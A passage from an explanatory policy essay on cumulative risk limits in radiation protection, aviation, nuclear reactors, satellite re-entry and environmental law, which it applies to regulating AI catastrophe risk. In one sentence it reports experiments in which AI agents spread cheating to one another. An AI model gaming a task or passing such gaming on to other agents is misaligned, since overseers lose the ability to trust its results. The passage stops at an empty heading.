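The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues conclude that the code appears to let companies compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how much security they need against theft. Guarding a model closely achieves little if thieves can download a better one for free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use a competitor's model to justify weaker safety measures, such as those that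 make a model refuse dangerous requests.

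## Radiation dose limits and the lower limits set for each source

Radiation regulators cap the total dose one person may receive from several sources, and set a lower limit for each source to help keep the total under the cap. Most countries follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity. The ICRP set out its current system in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007).

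A government first asks whether a use of radiation is justified, meaning that it does more good than harm. The test is lenient because the use does not have to be the best option available. ICRP ordinarily rejects a few uses without further analysis, such as adding radioactive material to toys, cosmetics or jewellery.

The operator of a justified source must then keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). "Reasonably" means the operator may consider cost, so the best plan is not always the one with the lowest dose. But the operator may not stop looking for improvements just because doses have reached some preset level.

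A plan that keeps the combined dose low at a reasonable cost could still expose a few people to far more radiation than everyone else. ICRP therefore adds a dose constraint, the highest yearly dose that planners may expect one source to give a person. Planners discard any plan that would exceed the constraint, then try to reduce doses further. If a dose from the source later exceeds it, someone should investigate, but regulators need not act for that reason alone.

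The last step is a dose limit, which caps a person's total dose from all regulated sources in normal operation. The limit is stricter for the public than for workers, who may receive an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years. (A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 millisieverts.) The total leaves out medical treatment and natural background radiation, and regulators count a person's doses at work separately from those they receive as a member of the public.

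### Why regulators can add doses together

Adding doses is useful only if the sum reflects the harm. ICRP uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that below about 100 millisieverts a year, the chance of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose and no dose is safe. ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 percent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), so each extra millisievert adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, whatever other doses the person has received.

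If there were a safe threshold at, for example, 0.5 millisieverts a year, two sources that each gave someone 0.3 would be harmless separately but not together. Regulators couldn't judge either source without knowing about the other. Under the linear model, they can calculate the harm from each source using its dose alone.

The model is hard to test at low doses because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, and normal variation in that figure would hide a few extra deaths from radiation. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, roughly equivalent to 100 millisieverts for this kind of exposure. Below that, the data cannot show whether the risk remains proportional.

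ICRP calls the linear no-threshold model scientifically plausible and prudent, but doubts anyone will find evidence that clearly confirms it. The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold. ICRP already makes some allowance for the body's ability to repair damage by assuming that a unit of dose does half as much harm at low doses as at high ones.

### The three levels

| Level | Dose per year | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Sources at this level within the public limit |
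|---|---|---|---|
| Public limit for all regulated sources | 1 millisievert | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| Maximum constraint for one waste disposal source | About 0.3 | 1 in 67,000 | 3 |
| Typical exemption level | About 0.01 | 1 in 2 million | 100 |

In AI terms, the dose limit is a cumulative threshold for one person, the constraint is a per-decision threshold, and the exemption level is a de minimis threshold. ICRP reduced the public limit from 5 millisieverts to 1 millisievert in 1985, and describes doses in this range as a marginal increase over natural background radiation.

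The constraint of 0.3 mSv per year leaves room under the dose limit for exposure from other sources. ICRP recommended it specifically for waste disposal, and national regulators can choose different values for other sources.

Regulators exempt a source from some or all of the rules when regulating it would take too much effort for the risk involved. International guidance from 1988 treated a dose of a few tens of microsieverts a year as trivial, but set the level for each exempt practice at about 10 microsieverts (0.01 millisieverts) a year because one person might be exposed to several such practices. A draft of ICRP's 2007 Recommendations gave the same figure as the minimum for any constraint.

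Someone who receives this dose of 0.01 millisieverts every year for 70 years has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of dying from the radiation. That is 35 times the 1 in a million lifetime risk that US regulators often use as a cut-off for chemicals.

### When the constraints keep the total below the limit

Suppose a family lives near several sources of radiation, such as a power plant, a waste store, a hospital and a laboratory. Each source has a dose constraint of 0.3 millisieverts a year.

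| Sources near the family | Total dose per year | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| One giving 0.25, and others giving 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Three giving 0.3 each | 0.90 | Yes |
| Four giving 0.3 each | 1.20 | No |
| Seven giving 0.15 each | 1.05 | No |
| Three giving 0.3 each, and 20 exempt sources giving 0.01 each | 1.10 | No |

With seven sources, the family exceeds the limit even though each source gives only half the dose its constraint allows. The constraints guarantee that a person's dose stays within the limit only if operators comply and the constraints for all the sources that reach that person, plus any exempt doses, total no more than 1 millisievert.

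ICRP acknowledges the objection that constraints may not protect people who live near several sources. It replies that one source will generally contribute most of a person's dose, as in the first row of the table. This is reasonable for radiation, since the dose usually falls with distance and the people most exposed to one plant are rarely those most exposed to another. But the reply relies on an assumption about where people live, and ICRP concedes that regulators can rarely assess a person's total dose from all sources.

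Doses can also build up over time, because people living near a plant that releases long-lived material receive a dose from earlier years' releases as well as the current year's. ICRP recommends checking future doses with the "dose commitment", which is the total dose that one year of operation will eventually cause. If one year's releases will eventually give a person 0.3 millisieverts, a plant that keeps operating in the same way will eventually give people 0.3 millisieverts every year, even if the dose in its first year is only 0.02. Where nobody can reliably predict the build-up, ICRP suggests a stricter constraint of about 0.1 millisieverts for the part of the dose that comes from long-lived material.

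An operator could try to evade a constraint by treating each building on a site as a separate source. ICRP warns against artificially dividing a source to avoid protective action, and against combining sources to exaggerate the need for it. Its definition of a source is loose enough to cover an X-ray machine or an entire power plant, so ICRP relies on regulators and operators to apply it in good faith.

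### Should tiny doses count as deaths?

A limit on each person's dose does not limit the number of people exposed. Collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, depends on both. If 10 million people each receive 0.01 millisieverts, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, this implies five deaths, the same as if 10,000 people had each received 10 millisieverts.

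ICRP uses collective dose mainly to compare ways of protecting workers. It says analysts should not use collective dose to predict cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the calculation involves large biological and statistical uncertainties that the result does not show. When analysts add up doses, they should state the range of doses and the period covered. ICRP also lets them give less weight to very low doses and to doses in the distant future, as long as the weighting is transparent.

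Critics can reply that this is inconsistent, because ICRP trusts the linear model enough to add up one person's small doses, and the same model implies that small doses to many people cause deaths. Whether those doses are counted can greatly change a disaster's estimated death toll. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, predicted up to about 4,000 deaths from the 1986 accident among some 600,000 of the most exposed people. In 2011 the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists included the much smaller doses to people elsewhere and estimated about 27,000 cancer deaths.

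ICRP is right that a single predicted death toll would suggest too much precision. But leaving small doses out of a decision amounts to assuming that they do no harm. If the linear model has a 50% chance of being right, and the alternative is that such doses are harmless, the expected toll in the example falls from five deaths to 2.5.

ICRP's advice on small collective doses has a similar problem. It says assessments of collective doses below 20 person-sieverts should note that the most likely number of extra health effects is zero. That is true, but at 10 person-sieverts the linear model still gives a 39 percent chance of at least one death.

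### The "below regulatory concern" policy

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy for exempting small sources, which it called "below regulatory concern". A practice could qualify if it gave nobody more than 0.1 millisieverts a year, or 0.01 if it would expose many people, as a consumer product might. Its collective dose also had to stay below 10 person-sieverts a year. Under the linear model, a practice at this collective limit would cause one death every two years.

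The NRC applied these criteria to each practice separately, although it had set the lower figure partly because one person might be exposed to several practices. Opponents feared that radioactive waste would end up in ordinary landfills and recycled goods. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991 after strong public opposition, and Congress revoked it in 1992.

The policy failed even though it limited both individual and collective doses. People may reject a small risk if they had no say in it and do not trust officials to keep track of how many more risks will follow. An AI regulator that declared some releases too safe to examine could meet the same opposition.

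### The American dispute over ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the ALARA principle. He also told it to consider "determinate" limits, under which operators would mainly have to show that doses were below a fixed number.

In its proposed rule, published in July 2026, the NRC found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation. It rejected determinate limits for cancer risk because there is no scientific consensus on a safe dose. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, below the 50 millisieverts a year that American workers may receive.

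The NRC nevertheless proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations. It argued that the test of reasonableness had gradually turned into an expectation that operators would make every available reduction. Operators often spent far more to avoid a unit of dose than the value the NRC had published for avoiding it. Five years earlier, when it rejected three petitions against the linear model, the NRC had defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable efforts.

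Under the proposed "graded approach", precautions would increase as doses approached the limit. For example, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) says that workers expected to receive more than 1 millisievert a year must have radiation training. The NRC estimates that the rule would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year.

The dose limits would generally stay the same, but *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC would raise its standard for radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts a year. At the new standard, four sources could bring a person's total dose to the public limit of 1 millisievert, compared with ten at the old one. The NRC expects real doses to stay much lower, because its calculation assumes that someone lives at the edge of the site.

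ALARA has provided much of the safety margin in this system by helping to keep workers' average doses far below the American limit of 50 millisieverts a year. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that she was concerned about keeping that limit without ALARA. The nuclear industry replies that it will continue to reduce doses, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would improve ALARA rather than abolish it.

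The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. If the NRC finalizes its rule, the change could take effect in early 2027, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. The ICRP has been reviewing its system since 2021, but as of 2026 the 2007 Recommendations were still its latest full set.

### How much of the system would work for AI

Inspectors can check whether a plant meets its dose constraint by measuring radiation or the material the plant releases, but nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. The closest equivalent in ICRP's system is its treatment of accidents, which the dose limit does not cover because the limit applies only to doses that people are certain to receive.

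For accidents, ICRP recommends a risk constraint for each source, under which a member of the public should have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying from radiation released in an accident there. Analysts estimate this chance by multiplying the chance of receiving a dose by the chance that the dose would be fatal. ICRP warns that the estimate can be unreliable when many unlikely events could start an accident, because analysts may not think of them all. This warning applies even more strongly to AI, because developers have much less experience of serious accidents.

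A constraint on individual risk would also be a poor way to limit AI catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people at random out of 8 billion. Each person's risk of dying would be 1/8,000 of the catastrophe's probability, so the constraint would allow a single developer an 8 percent chance of causing it every year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same constraint would allow a chance of only 0.001 percent. A limit for AI should therefore apply to the probability of the catastrophe itself and be stricter for larger catastrophes.

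ICRP's presumption that one source will dominate does not hold for AI either. A catastrophe from any developer's model could harm people anywhere, so distance offers little protection. If the limit for the decade were 1 percent and each developer had a constraint of 0.3 percent, three developers using their full allowance would total 0.9 percent and stay within the limit. Five would total 1.5 percent, so the constraints would have to shrink as new developers entered.

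Even well-chosen constraints could fail if AI systems made one another more dangerous. The linear model lets regulators assess each source of radiation separately, and ICRP has found no firm evidence that radiation and other hazards amplify each other at low doses. But in Vaid's experiments, AI agents spread cheating to one another, so a regulator would have to leave part of the total limit unallocated to allow for such interactions.

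The ALARA principle is easier to apply to AI, because a developer can often tell which of two options is safer without knowing exactly how risky either is. If better security would make a model much harder to steal at little cost, the developer should add it even if the model already meets its constraint. The American dispute suggests that a regulator should also say how much developers must spend for a given reduction in risk. Without such a rule, developers might do too little or not know when they had done enough.

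The dose commitment would be useful for models that developers cannot withdraw, such as those whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Suppose developers release 20 such models a year, and each stays in use for ten years, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The models released in the first year create a 0.2 percent risk that year. By the tenth year, 200 models are in use and the yearly risk is 2 percent, although no new model is more dangerous than the first. A regulator who counted all ten years of risk when approving each model would foresee this increase from the start.

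## How engineers divide an allowed total among many parts

Radiation regulators set a limit for each source and rely on few people living near several sources. Aircraft regulators started from the accident rate they would accept for a whole aircraft, then used it to set a limit for each thing that could go wrong.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The calculation dates from the 1960s, when British regulators had to certify Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the steps. The British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems, such as hydraulics and flight controls, caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. A new design should therefore have no more than one severe accident caused by system faults per 10 million flight hours.

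To check a design against that figure, engineers would have had to add up the risk from every dangerous fault in the aircraft. The regulators found this impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 "catastrophic failure conditions" and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls. Several different faults might cause the same condition. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

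A fixed share lets the engineers working on one system finish their analysis without waiting for everyone else's. European regulators acknowledged in *AMJ 25.1309*, an older version of their guidance, that they had assumed the figure of about 100 "arbitrarily", because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target without analysing all its systems together.

The limit stays the same if an aircraft has more than 100 such conditions. With 200 conditions at the limit, systems would cause twice as many accidents as intended. With 1,000, they would cause one accident per million hours, the rate the British regulators had started from for accidents of all kinds. The FAA also lets a calculated probability of up to 3 in a billion count as "on the order of" 1 in a billion. Some conditions may be far less likely than the limit allows, which leaves room in the total for others.

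The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under this system have been acceptably safe in service. It says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. That safety record is now a better justification for the limit than the original arithmetic.

A limit per flight hour also does not restrict the number of hours flown. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A single condition at the limit would have a 7 percent chance of occurring in that time, but 100 of them would cause 7.5 accidents on average. The FAA therefore also has a qualitative standard that a given catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type.

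### Checks that the numbers cannot replace

The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic, so a low probability alone is not enough. The FAA makes only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that it would never happen.

A catastrophe then normally requires several failures at once, and its probability depends on whether they are independent. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the limit for losing both is once in a billion hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the allowed rate. But if just 1 percent of the failures have a cause that disables both computers, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is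 100 times the allowed rate.

Manufacturers look for such common causes in three ways. They examine each area of the aircraft to see whether a fault in one system could damage others nearby. They study outside events that could disable several systems at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike. They also check whether supposedly separate systems share a design error, a manufacturing fault or a maintenance mistake.

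Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is 0.5 percent on average. Testing it every 10,000 hours would raise this to about 5 percent. The FAA expects manufacturers to eliminate important hidden failures where practical, and regular inspections can limit how long the others last.

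For some dangers, nobody can calculate a useful probability. Emergency exits and lighting matter only in an evacuation, and evacuations vary so much that the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability calculation. For complex electronics and software, manufacturers add checks on how engineers specify, build and test the system. AI models are more like this software than like a pump with a known failure rate.

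### Nuclear reactors and the size of the fleet

Nuclear regulators commonly set a goal of no more than one core damage accident, in which the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this goal to each reactor separately. A fleet of 400 reactors that just met the goal would have one such accident about every 25 years. If the fleet tripled, the average gap would shrink to about eight years, although no reactor had become more dangerous. To keep the gap at 25 years, the limit for each reactor would have to be one accident per 30,000 years.

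The record has been worse than the goal. Commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years. But core damage does not always harm the public. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation because the containment building largely held.

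Fukushima also exposed a problem with studying reactors one at a time. The tsunami cut off power to several reactors at once, so staff had to handle several emergencies at the same time. Hydrogen from one reactor then passed through shared pipework into another reactor's building and exploded there.

A danger shared by several reactors, such as an earthquake, makes accidents rarer but larger, as does a flaw shared by many AI models. A limit only on the chance of any accident at a site would therefore favour reactors that all fail together over reactors that fail separately. A regulator also needs to limit the amount of radioactive material released.

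In 2012 the US regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare to cool all the reactors on a site in a single emergency. It also included accidents involving more than one reactor in a risk study of a two-reactor site in Georgia. Canada's regulator requires operators to consider how reactors at one plant affect each other, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has published methods for assessing whole sites. But few regulators have turned these assessments into a numerical limit for a site, and none has authority over all the world's reactors.

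### Falling satellites

Operators dispose of most satellites in low orbits by letting them fall into the atmosphere, where much of the material burns up. Under US government guidelines from 2001, the chance that debris from any one object will injure or kill someone should be below 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 objects fell and each posed a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, they would cause one casualty on average, and the chance of at least one casualty would be 63 percent.

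The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, used a study commissioned from the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation to estimate the danger from 12 proposed constellations, or groups of satellites that work together. If the constellations grew as planned, by 2035 some of their debris would survive re-entry as 28,000 hazardous fragments a year, causing an average of 0.6 casualties a year on the ground. The corresponding figure for all falling space objects in 2021 was 0.07.

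The FAA expected about 10,000 satellites to fall each year, so the average risk per satellite would be about 0.6 in 10,000. The estimate could hold even if every satellite met the limit. (The report also gives a 61 percent chance of a death on the ground in 2035, but an average of 0.61 casualties implies only about a 46 percent chance of at least one.) The Aerospace Corporation's undated *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards* estimated up to one casualty on the ground every ten years.

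More than 85 percent of the risk in the 2023 estimate came from SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. The study assumed that each satellite would leave three pieces weighing 300 grams, but SpaceX said the satellites burned up completely. AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk from Starlink Debris* reports that the company complained that the study relied on 23-year-old NASA research into Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up. The Aerospace Corporation said it was talking to SpaceX and others to "review and update the data", according to KTVZ, an Oregon news station.

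Some evidence supported SpaceX. In *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt*, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell notes that more than 350 Starlink satellites had fallen without any reports of debris on the ground. If each had dropped three pieces, about 300 pieces should have landed outside the oceans. But a 300-gram piece in a forest or field is easy to miss, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing survived.

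In August 2024, a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite was found on a farm in Saskatchewan. Starlink says standard NASA and European software had predicted this part would burn up. A rocket fault had left the satellite in a very low orbit, and it did not tumble and break up as early as usual. The company corrected its models and changed its latest design. It now estimates the risk from each of its newest satellites at less than 1 in 100 million, partly because it plans to steer them towards open ocean.

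At that rate, 10,000 satellites a year would cause at most 0.0001 casualties on average, or 6,000 times fewer than the FAA's estimate. The Canadian fragment is a good reason for outsiders to test the company's figure, although it does not confirm the FAA's, since it came from an abnormal flight. In a later status report, SpaceX (2026) went further and claimed "no calculable risk to life on the ground".

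### A limit for the whole constellation

France now limits the total risk from a large satellite constellation as well as the risk from each satellite. The *Technical Regulation Order* (2025), in a translation published by the French space agency, CNES, covers applications made since July 2024. It keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 for each returning object and adds a limit of 1 in 100 for all returns from one "mega-constellation". In a consultation draft, CNES defined this as at least 100 working satellites, the number at which the two limits allow the same total risk.

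| Satellites that return | Average casualties if each is at 1 in 10,000 | Average risk allowed per satellite under the French total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |

The same order sets both kinds of limit for spacecraft that service other satellites. The chance of a spacecraft leaving its safe approach path, and so risking a collision, must be below 1 percent for each approach and below 5 percent over its lifetime. A spacecraft that came close to the 1 percent limit every time could make only five approaches.

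Another French rule adjusts only partly for the number of satellites in a constellation. For applications from 2027, each satellite in a constellation of ten must have more than a 91 percent chance of successful disposal. The threshold rises to 95 percent for constellations of 50 and stays there for larger ones, so a constellation of 1,000 could leave about 50 satellites in orbit.

The French limit on casualties still applies to each constellation separately. If 12 constellations each had a 1 percent chance of causing a casualty, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 11.4 percent. Other countries could also license constellations under weaker rules.

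Since 2019, US guidelines have advised operators of large satellite constellations to limit their cumulative risk, but have not set a number. When the FAA wrote its 2023 report, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, limited only the risk from each satellite. It had asked for comments on a cumulative limit. Companies with large constellations preferred limits per satellite, while others preferred to count the total risk.

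The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) has since replaced the agency's licensing rules. The FCC chairman said the new system would let companies operate "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites". With that many satellites, the difference between limiting each one and limiting the total would be far larger than in 2001.

Canada faced a similar question about collisions in orbit. The *Decision on Changes to Licensing Requirements and Conditions of Licence* (2026), from the government department ISED, requires all operators to assess their orbits in the same way, whatever the size of their constellations. The operator Telesat had argued that risk does not depend on constellation size. That may be true of the risk from each satellite, but the total risk still grows with the number of satellites.

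### Who keeps track of the total

An aircraft manufacturer controls the whole design and submits it to one regulator, so someone can count the failure conditions and check whether they are independent. The design is also largely settled before passengers fly, and engineers can measure the failure rates of many of its parts. A satellite regulator's task is harder because companies keep adding satellites and disagree with outside experts about how much debris survives. AI developers also keep adding models, nobody has measured how often a model causes a catastrophe, and the models may share hidden faults.

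Even with good risk estimates, someone has to decide how to divide the total. The FAA asks whether a yearly risk budget for satellites should go to the first companies to apply or be shared equally among all that year's applicants. Equal sharing would require them all to apply at the start of the year. A regulator could use a rolling average instead, but would still have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it is likely to fall, and the year it falls can be very uncertain.

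No US agency could enforce such a budget worldwide. If a company launched 50 satellites from the United States and 50 on foreign rockets, the FAA could probably regulate only the first group. The FAA also says it would not limit cumulative risk if the FCC began to do so.

The FAA treats accumulation differently in two parts of its review for a launch licence, which may cover many launches. For public safety, each launch must meet the same criteria, so "the number of launches does not matter". In the environmental review, the FAA has to consider the launches' cumulative effects.

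## Environmental law against splitting projects into small pieces

Environmental law has two rules about small contributions. One forbids splitting a single project into pieces (segmentation). The other requires officials to judge a project together with everything else that affects the same place, including the work of unrelated companies.

Suppose a country reviews any development of 50 or more houses, and a builder submits five applications for 10 houses each next to a marsh. The rule against segmentation treats them as one project. If five unrelated builders submit the applications, the projects are separate, but the rule on cumulative effects still requires officials to consider the combined damage to the marsh. For AI, the first rule corresponds to the case of one company releasing a series of updates, and the second to the case of many companies.

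### How the American rules developed

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It does not forbid damage, so an agency may still approve a project after properly describing a serious harm. NEPA can make officials consider the combined effects of many projects, but it sets no limit on those effects.

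In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), an environmental group wanted one study of coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to require it because the government had not proposed a plan for the whole region. But the Court said that when an agency has several coal proposals pending at once that would have a combined effect on a region, it must consider them together. Mines that companies were only contemplating did not count, so companies could avoid a combined review by applying one after another.

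The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, closed much of this gap with regulations in 1978. It defined a cumulative impact as the effect of one action added to "past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever undertakes them. The definition expressly included minor actions that together become significant over time.

The same regulations required agencies to study "connected actions" in one review. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action that justified them.

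*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) shows how the test worked. The US Forest Service wanted to build a road in an Idaho forest and study the environmental effects of the timber sales later. A federal appeals court found that neither the road nor the timber sales would go ahead without the other. It required a single study of both before construction, because a finished road would bias later decisions in favour of logging.

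Some parts of a larger plan can be assessed separately. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), a court allowed the government to assess the first four miles of a planned 18-mile subway in Los Angeles on their own. The court asked whether the segment had sensible end points ("logical termini") and would be useful even if nobody built the rest. It also asked whether building the segment would rule out alternatives or commit federal money to later segments.

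In *Delaware Riverkeeper v. FERC* (2014), the court applied both rules to a gas pipeline in the north-eastern United States. The pipeline company upgraded one stretch through four projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed one without considering the other three. According to ELR's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (2014), FERC argued that separate reviews were justified because each project measurably increased the pipeline's capacity.

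The court disagreed, finding that FERC had wrongly segmented the work and had also failed to analyse its cumulative impacts. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the first project was under construction during FERC's review and applications for two others were already pending. One of the three judges, Brown (2014), wrote a separate opinion in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that supported only the second finding. A regulator may not need to decide whether four projects are really one if it has to add up their effects anyway.

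### The American reversal

The 1978 definition was in regulations, not in the statute, so a president could remove it without Congress. The first Trump administration deleted it in 2020 and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing all its NEPA regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the Council made it final in January 2026.

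NEPA itself still requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects. In February 2025 guidance, the Council noted that the statute does not use the term "cumulative effects" and told agencies to consider foreseeable effects whether or not they could be called cumulative. Agencies now rely largely on their own procedures, so they no longer share a definition of the term.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the reviews further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had ruled that the board should also have studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere.

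The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or space from the one it is approving, or that are outside its control. Courts must also give agencies "substantial" deference. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a court does not always have to cancel an approval when the review was faulty.

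Three of the eight justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the board had no power to reject the railway over what others did with the oil, so studying those effects would have served no purpose.

*Seven County* did not overturn *Kleppe* or concern a single project cut into pieces. But the deference it gives agencies makes it harder to challenge one that defines a project narrowly. Later in 2025, a federal appeals court upheld FERC's review of a 1,000-foot pipeline crossing at the Mexican border. FERC had not assessed the 157-mile Texas pipeline that would supply the crossing, which was outside FERC's jurisdiction.

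Congress has concentrated on speeding up reviews. A law passed in July 2025 lets companies pay 125 percent of a review's expected cost for a shorter deadline. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, a bill that would amend NEPA itself to set tighter limits on the scope of reviews.

### Thresholds in European law

A European directive of 1985 requires countries to assess projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects. For many types of project, countries may set size thresholds below which no assessment is needed. Ireland set the threshold at 50 hectares for peat extraction and 70 hectares for new forests.

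In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering only the size of projects, although a small project can do great damage in a sensitive place. Ireland had also not ensured that projects couldn't be split to defeat the directive's purpose. No peat project had been assessed, even though mechanised small-scale extraction was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The court warned that ignoring cumulative effects could let every project of a certain type escape assessment.

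*Ecologistas en Acción* (2008) concerned a large upgrade of Madrid's ring road, which the city had divided into separate projects. The court repeated that projects with significant combined effects must not avoid an assessment by being split up. It also held that improving an existing road can count as building a new one if the work is equivalent to construction in its size and manner, so the city could not avoid an assessment just by calling the work an improvement.

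The European Union's Habitats Directive is stricter than NEPA because it can block a project. It protects a network of nature areas called Natura 2000. If a project might significantly affect one of these areas, alone or "in combination with other plans or projects", officials must assess it. They may ordinarily approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave the area's natural features intact. Projects of overriding public interest are an exception, but only if no alternative exists and the government compensates for the damage.

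### The Dutch nitrogen budget

The Netherlands tried to turn this test into a shared budget. Farms, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds that settle on protected land and overfertilise it, which drives out plants adapted to poor soil. Each new barn or road adds very little, but many areas already receive more nitrogen than they can tolerate. Compendium voor de Leefomgeving's *Stikstofdepositie, 1990-2025* (2026) puts average nitrogen deposition across the country in 2024 at about 1,410 moles per hectare, or roughly 20 kilograms.

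The Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), or nitrogen action programme, began in July 2015 and covered 118 protected areas. *PAS op de plaats. En nu?* (Frins, 2019) describes the programme's two aims as reducing nitrogen and promoting economic development. The government calculated how much its planned measures would reduce pollution and made part of that expected reduction available to new activities. This "deposition room" worked like a risk budget for each area, although it limited an amount of pollution rather than a probability.

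| Nitrogen a project would add, in moles per hectare a year | What the business had to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Nothing |
| More than 0.05, up to 1 | Notify the authorities, in some sectors |
| More than 1 | Obtain a permit and a share of the remaining room |

One mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams, so the upper threshold was about 0.07 percent of today's average. The designers knew that many projects below it could add up. They reserved some of each area's room for small projects, and once 95 percent of that reserve was used, the threshold in that area dropped from 1 mole to 0.05. Lowering a de minimis threshold as contributions accumulate is a sensible way to deal with project splitting.

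The programme failed for a different reason. In November 2018 the European Court of Justice accepted that a country may assess many small projects together in advance and then exempt them individually, provided the joint assessment meets the directive's normal standard of certainty. Officials may not count the benefits of future measures if those benefits are uncertain at the time of the assessment.

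Suppose an area receives 1,500 moles and the government expects new measures to remove 100. It immediately gives new farms permits to add 50. If the measures work, the area ends up at 1,450. If they remove only 20, it ends up at 1,530, which is worse than at the start.

On 29 May 2019, the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such cases, applied the European ruling in *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (Raad van State, 2019). It annulled six permits for farms in the province of North Brabant, near two protected peatlands, because the programme had relied on measures whose benefits were not yet certain.

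The consequences reached far beyond the six farms. The exemption for activities below the threshold was no longer valid either, as the province of South Holland noted in *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019). The room reserved for priority projects, including Lelystad Airport, also disappeared, as infrastructure minister Van Nieuwenhuizen Wijbenga (2019) told parliament. Thousands of building projects stalled. Businesses that had correctly notified the authorities under the old threshold no longer had a valid permit, and many still don't.

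In 2021 the government tried again with an exemption for construction work, whose emissions are small and temporary. Like the earlier exemption, it relied on offsetting reductions that the government had promised but not yet achieved. The Council of State struck it down in November 2022, again because those reductions were not certain enough.

### The dispute over a higher calculation floor

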